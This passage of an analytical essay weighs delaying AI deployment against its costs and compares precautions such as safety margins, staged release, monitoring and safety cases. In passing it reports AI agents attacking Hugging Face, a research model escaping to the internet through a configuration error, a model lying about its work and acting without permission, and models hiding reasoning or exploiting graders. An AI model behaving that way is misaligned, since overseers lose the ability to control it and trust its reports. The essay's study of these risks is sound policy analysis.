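With a loss of 750 per period, a 10% chance of danger and no possibility of reversal, the best plan in his model is to adopt at 69% of full scale in the first period and then expand if no harm appears.

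Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans as showing that the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when people can learn about harms only through real-world use. He thinks this applies to misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. A laboratory study can show that students can cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools will change over the following ten years. The journal version, Gans (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

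Some surprises were discovered through use and others through laboratory research. When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, people probably learned more from using it than they would have from waiting longer, and the mistake was easy to reverse. But researchers discovered emergent misalignment in the laboratory without releasing a misaligned model, though they needed GPT-4o to exist first. Pausing the training of new models would therefore slow some laboratory research, but delaying the release of a finished model need not.

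Gans says he is mostly concerned with harms like those of the internet revolution, and his conclusion doesn't carry over well to larger harms. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, learning by use is worth little. Small trials are also nearly useless in his model, because a trial at one-tenth scale has only a one-in-ten chance of detecting a danger that exists. If the chance of danger starts at 10%, a trial that finds nothing lowers it only to 9.1%. Real trials can do much better when developers deliberately look for trouble. In his 2024 column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself recommends small experiments over a pause, because AI's unintended effects are likely to be hard to reverse.

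### Learning by both routes, and research during the wait

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting, and whose scale can't be reduced once it has grown. The company knows more about the technology than the regulator does, but it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. The regulator can't simply ask the company what it knows. As their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains, companies often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

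Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit on how far a company may develop a technology, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. In each period the regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. If the company chooses to stop short of the limit, it has usually seen a reason to worry, and stopping is then good for everyone else too. They prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows. The proof doesn't determine how high the limit for AI should be, since that depends on the regulator's own estimates of benefit and harm.

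These models mostly assume that learning happens on its own. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a developer has to learn through safety research, which uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers or build stronger models. Nobody knows how productive that research is, or therefore how much a month of delay would improve safety.

Gan also separates the risk of each step to a stronger model from the risk of each month that a capable model is in use. Slowing down adds months without removing any steps, so delay without useful research would increase the total risk. The simple two-period example leaves out this risk of waiting.

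His numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed for 18 months. To keep the risk near 1% a month, safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this would take at least 17 months even if all computing power went to safety research. But a rival would catch up if the leader delayed by more than about a year, so development can take 30 months at most. The leader can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

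One of Gan's plans is to do safety research first and then follow the full-speed path. At the lowest productivity for which this plan meets both limits, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. At the assumed productivity, the smallest loss to customers under a plan of this kind is about 4%. Someone who started with a 5% risk would gain much less from either plan.

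### What delay costs

Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If the system in the example designs medicines, the first 100 may include patients who won't live until the second period. That loss is irreversible too. The OECD similarly notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover.

Caution can also discourage work that nobody meant to stop. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law.

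The calculation should include these drawbacks of waiting, which can change the result. If the system yields 140 per period instead of 100, deploying now is worth 130 and waiting 126. If it yields 100 but the loss would fall on everyone even if a rival released the same system, waiting stops being better once the chance of a rival releasing it during the wait exceeds 27%.

A developer also should not wait indefinitely. If it waits and finds no danger, it should become more willing to deploy. If a test that catches 71% of dangers finds none, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 3%, which is too low to justify another wait on the same terms. Option value doesn't justify asking for more time whatever the tests find, because an option has no value if nobody will ever use it.

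### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule about acting before science is certain. Gollier and colleagues trace it to international treaties, including the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious environmental damage. A 1995 French law adds that the cost must be acceptable. Under both versions, governments should not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but they are not required to forbid everything that might do harm.

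The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized stronger versions of the precautionary principle. A rule against every choice that might cause serious harm forbids both acting and waiting when either might cause it. A government that banned an AI system for fear of an accident would break the rule if the system could have prevented an epidemic.

Waiting can also cause losses, which is a decisive objection to any rule that considers only the risks of acting. It doesn't refute the argument from option value, which compares deploying with waiting and sometimes supports deploying. But because either choice can cause irreversible losses, defenders of caution can't justify waiting on the grounds of irreversibility alone.

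Gollier and Treich add in *Precautionary principle* that people can misuse a lack of evidence to promote their own interests, for example to protect an industry from foreign competition. An AI company with a large lead could similarly present a barrier against its rivals as a safety measure.

### Whether the argument would have stopped every new technology

People have worried about new machines since at least the Luddites, and nobody could have ruled out a disaster from most of them. If uncertainty about irreversible harm justifies waiting, then perhaps people should not yet have started using fire or printing, which are Cowen's examples.

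The formula doesn't imply that uncertainty about harm is always a reason to wait. Studying the printing press before its first use would have revealed almost nothing about the religious wars of later centuries, so *q* was close to zero. Aeroplanes killed people from early on, but each crash harmed only those nearby, so flying a few aeroplanes could show how dangerous they were while risking only a small fraction of the possible loss.

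Societies already require tests before some products are used. Gans mentions medicines, medical treatments and building codes. Doctors can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers, and most of what they learn will still be true when millions take it. Sometimes people should have waited and didn't. Gollier and colleagues recall that scientists were once unsure whether asbestos caused cancer and, in the mid-1980s, whether blood products could transmit AIDS.

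The argument is most likely to justify waiting too often when the imagined loss is enormous. If the loss is a million times the yield of one period, waiting is better whenever *p* × *q* is above one in a million, and hardly anyone can show that a new technology is safer than that. If the loss is extinction, waiting would seem to be better almost every time under the formula.

Ord and colleagues gave part of the answer when they discussed the dropped pencil. They argued that only the difference between the chances of causing and preventing a catastrophe matters, and that for most technologies nobody has any evidence of a difference. Someone who wants to delay a particular AI model therefore has to explain why it is more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one, and what people would learn from the delay.

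The benefit lost by waiting also varies a great deal between decisions about the same model. Suppose a company already offers a model through its own servers and is considering whether to publish the weights. Most customers can use the model either way, so publishing might add only 20 per period instead of 100. With an irreversible loss of 1,500, waiting is better whenever *p* × *q* is above about 1.4%. For the original release on the company's servers, with the same loss, waiting would have been better only above about 7%, and that threshold would have been higher if the company could have limited the damage by switching the model off.

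## Which precautions work without good predictions

Holding a model back isn't always the best precaution. Developers can also test a model, monitor it or release it gradually, and governments can pass laws. All of these require some prediction, because people have to decide what to guard against. That is awkward for an argument based on how badly people predict, but some precautions need much less foresight than others.

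A law requiring developers to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons works only if somebody has thought of the danger, worked out how to test for it and decided how much help is too much. A law requiring developers to report any damage a model does to outside systems needs almost no foresight. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face even if nobody had imagined that agents would organise themselves.

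| Precaution | What people need to know beforehand | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against a named danger | What the danger is, how to test for it and where to draw the line | The harm is of another kind |
| Safety margin | Roughly how wrong earlier forecasts were | The error is bigger than any before it |
| Staged release | That trouble appears on a small scale first | The first sign of trouble is the disaster |
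| Monitoring | Roughly what misbehaviour looks like | People can't read what the model is doing |
| Keeping steps reversible | Which steps nobody can undo | The damage comes before anyone reverses the step |
| Incident reporting | Almost nothing | Nobody notices the incident, or nobody acts on the report |

The worse people are at predicting an AI system's behavior, the less they should rely on rules against specific dangers. Such rules are still worth having for well-understood dangers, because they don't restrict anything else.

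### Safety factors

Engineers built bridges long before they had a good theory of how metal fails. They coped by making structures stronger than their calculations required:

*safety factor = load at which the structure fails ÷ largest load expected in use*

The structure of a passenger aircraft usually has a safety factor of 1.5, and lift cables have a factor of around ten. Engineers generally choose a larger factor when they know less about the material or the load.

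A large safety factor can also cover problems that nobody predicted. In the 1870s, the engineers of the Brooklyn Bridge discovered that a contractor had been cheating them with bad wire, and much of it was already in the cables. Washington Roebling, the chief engineer, had designed the cables to be about six times as strong as necessary. He calculated that even with the bad wire they would still be several times as strong as they needed to be, and he ordered about 150 extra wires for each one.

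A developer can add a margin to a forecast in the same way. Experts' median forecast for the score on LiveCodeBench Pro was 14%, and a model reached 33%. Preparing for double the forecast would not have been enough, because the actual score was about 2.4 times the forecast.

Developers can also leave a margin by testing more often. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post. Anthropic's policy at the time set the interval at a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for OpenAI's interval because models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, and some other change that affects risk might take only a threefold increase. An ability that emerges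 over a threefold increase could do so entirely between two of Anthropic's tests, whereas testing at every doubling would place at least one test while it was emerging.

The comparison with bridges fails in three ways. Engineers choose safety factors from long records of how similar parts failed, and no such record exists for a new model. Honesty has no unit of measurement, so a developer can't make a model twice as honest as it needs to be. And unlike the wind on a bridge, an agent with a hard task may try every weakness it can find.

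OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, but if a shared flaw makes all three miss the same attempts, one in ten does. Extra layers therefore help much less against a system that can find such a flaw.

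### Drug trials

Chemistry and animal experiments are poor guides to what a new drug will do in people, and roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. Regulators respond by requiring trials in phases, each with more people than the last. The rule of three gives the highest rate of a serious side effect that a phase with no cases leaves open:

| Phase | Typical number of people | Rate still possible after no cases |
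|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 50 | 6% |
| 2: whether it seems to work | 300 | 1% |
| 3: comparison with other treatment | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Doctors give a new drug to thousands of people only after smaller trials have shown that common dangers are unlikely, and they keep watching for rare ones once it is on sale. This protects people even when doctors don't know how the drug works.

A 2006 drug trial in London shows the value of using more than one precaution. Six volunteers received TGN1412 at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. All six became critically ill, though they survived. The low dose did not prevent harm, but the small size of the trial limited it to six people. The doctors had given the doses only minutes apart, and regulators later advised longer gaps between the first volunteers.

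AI companies also release models in stages, but they learn less from each stage than drug companies do. A model, unlike a drug, can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and developers keep changing the model, whereas a drug stays the same from one phase to the next. Testing a model can also endanger outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, while a drug trial mostly endangers people who agreed to take part. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while AI companies sometimes replace their best models within months.

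### Policies for the same uncertainty

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei recommends limited rules while people learn whether there is evidence for stronger ones, because regulations often backfire, especially for technologies that change quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written later that year, explains why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real danger.

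Amodei says in the same essay that the risks are now clearly here, so by his own account the evidence he was waiting for arrived within months. He wants outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that failed. He also worries that governments are at least a year behind, which is a serious problem for a policy of waiting for evidence before legislating.

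Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before acting isn't neutral, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish, and researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than unprecedented ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. The paper recommends rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

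Reporting rules are a good answer to the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early, on little evidence, and acting too late. Such rules need little evidence to justify them and help people write better ones later. But companies can comply without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

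In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify drastic restrictions. They also argue that limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies would leave society with no other protection if one of those companies made a mistake or had its model stolen. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. For example, software companies could use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and governments could fund early-warning systems.

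Building resilience doesn't require predicting which model will misbehave, because better-defended computers help against criminals as well as stray agents. The case for it is strong when people can survive and repair the harm, as Hugging Face did, but weaker when the harm is so large that nobody could recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms are unlikely, partly because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. That is also a forecast, and resilience alone is enough only if they are right.

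By September 2026 Amodei wanted more than testing, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments.

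He still thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about these risks by studying them. Current models do show the problems, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

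Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Even a ban depends on prediction, because somebody would have to recognise such a system before a company built it. If capability forecasts are as poor as the evidence suggests, the law would have to set its limit well below the dangerous level, and would then forbid a good deal of harmless work. Its supporters may accept that to prevent an irreversible loss.

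*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds. How well a model predicts text would partly determine when it reaches a threshold. Developers can forecast this measure accurately, but two companies' models could reach the same threshold with quite different abilities and risks. The proposal doesn't yet set the thresholds.

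### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also tightened security on its research systems and extended its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

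In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

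During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the internet. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Anyone extrapolating from the improvement between Sol and Astra would have expected the next version to behave even better. Tests before release caught the problem without anyone having to predict it, though they could only catch faults the model showed during testing.

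OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to withhold the model as normal business, since users wouldn't have liked it. If so, the decision is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because a company has commercial reasons to withhold a bad product. It would be harder for a company to withhold a dangerous model that users liked.

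In late September OpenAI also proposed that developers write a safety case before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested safety cases for developing models as well as deploying them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

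*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training would work. The training team writes the safety case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any of them can veto the training run. If an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long, training stops automatically. OpenAI would publish the results of investigations into serious incidents. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of finished models.

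A safety case needs a lot of prediction, since the developer has to show that a run will be safe. But if nobody can predict this convincingly, the run doesn't go ahead, so ignorance leads to delay instead of an accident. The dissent also makes somebody look for the hidden flaws in reassuring arguments that Ord and colleagues warned about. But OpenAI's own leaders, who also want the model, decide whether the case is good enough.

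In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a future law could set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

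At the start of December 2026, both companies had slowed some of their work, but neither had stopped. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says that the postponed pre-training will begin in January and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Both companies have let in outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz says the evaluators have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

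### Precautions that backfire

People who can't predict what a model will do may not be able to predict what a precaution will do either. Nora Belrose made this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that researchers learn how to align models by working with the newest ones, so a long pause would push them back towards theory. She also argued that AI development would move to countries without a pause, and that chips would keep improving during the pause, so model capabilities would jump suddenly when it ended.

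If the computing power available for training doubled every year, the first model after a three-year pause could use eight times as much as the last one before it. Nobody would have had a chance to see how models trained with amounts in between affect people. A rule that made developers increase computing power in steps after the pause would reduce this problem, if they obeyed it.

The pauses of 2026 don't test Belrose's prediction, because they were short and voluntary and researchers could keep studying existing models. Amodei agrees with part of her case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to a unilateral stop, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone.

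Smaller precautions can backfire too. If training penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave that reasoning out and carry on misbehaving. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automatic graders from seeing a model's reasoning. The safeguards that stop commercial models from helping hackers also stopped them from helping Hugging Face investigate a break-in to its systems.

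Precautions can have unforeseen side effects, which is a reason to prefer reversible ones. For example, a company that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, and a law with an expiry date does less lasting damage if it is mistaken. The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban, unless its supporters can show that the danger is likely enough and irreversible.

A drawback of reversible pauses is that a company free to end one at any time may do so when a rival catches up. It would be better for the company to state in advance what evidence would end the pause and let someone outside the company check that evidence.

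### Learning to predict better

Another response to unpredictability is to make systems more predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, and that people should use a system only where they can predict that it will be safe. Before the system starts a task, a second program could estimate the chance of harm and refuse the task if it is too high.

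Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and one task in ten is unusual. It fails on about 1.1% of tasks overall. If a second program can recognise the unusual tasks and refuse them, the failure rate on the remaining tasks is 0.1%, although the system itself is no better and a tenth of the tasks are left undone. This helps only if the second program recognises the tasks on which the system is likely to fail, and a new kind of failure may come from a task that looks ordinary.

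Prediction also affects who pays for harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that liability usually covers foreseeable risks, which could reward developers for not looking for them. It suggests basing liability on whether any available, diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the developer didn't use it. Under that standard, better forecasting would give companies more reason to check for risks. The forecaster that ranks datasets by risk before fine-tuning could eventually become such a method.

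Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model, so that people don't have to infer everything from its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

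Only the team with an ordinary customer's access missed the problem, which supports giving outside evaluators deep access. Interpretability explains only part of the other teams' success, because they also searched the training data. These teams knew that something was wrong, whereas evaluators inside a company have to examine models without knowing whether there is anything to find.
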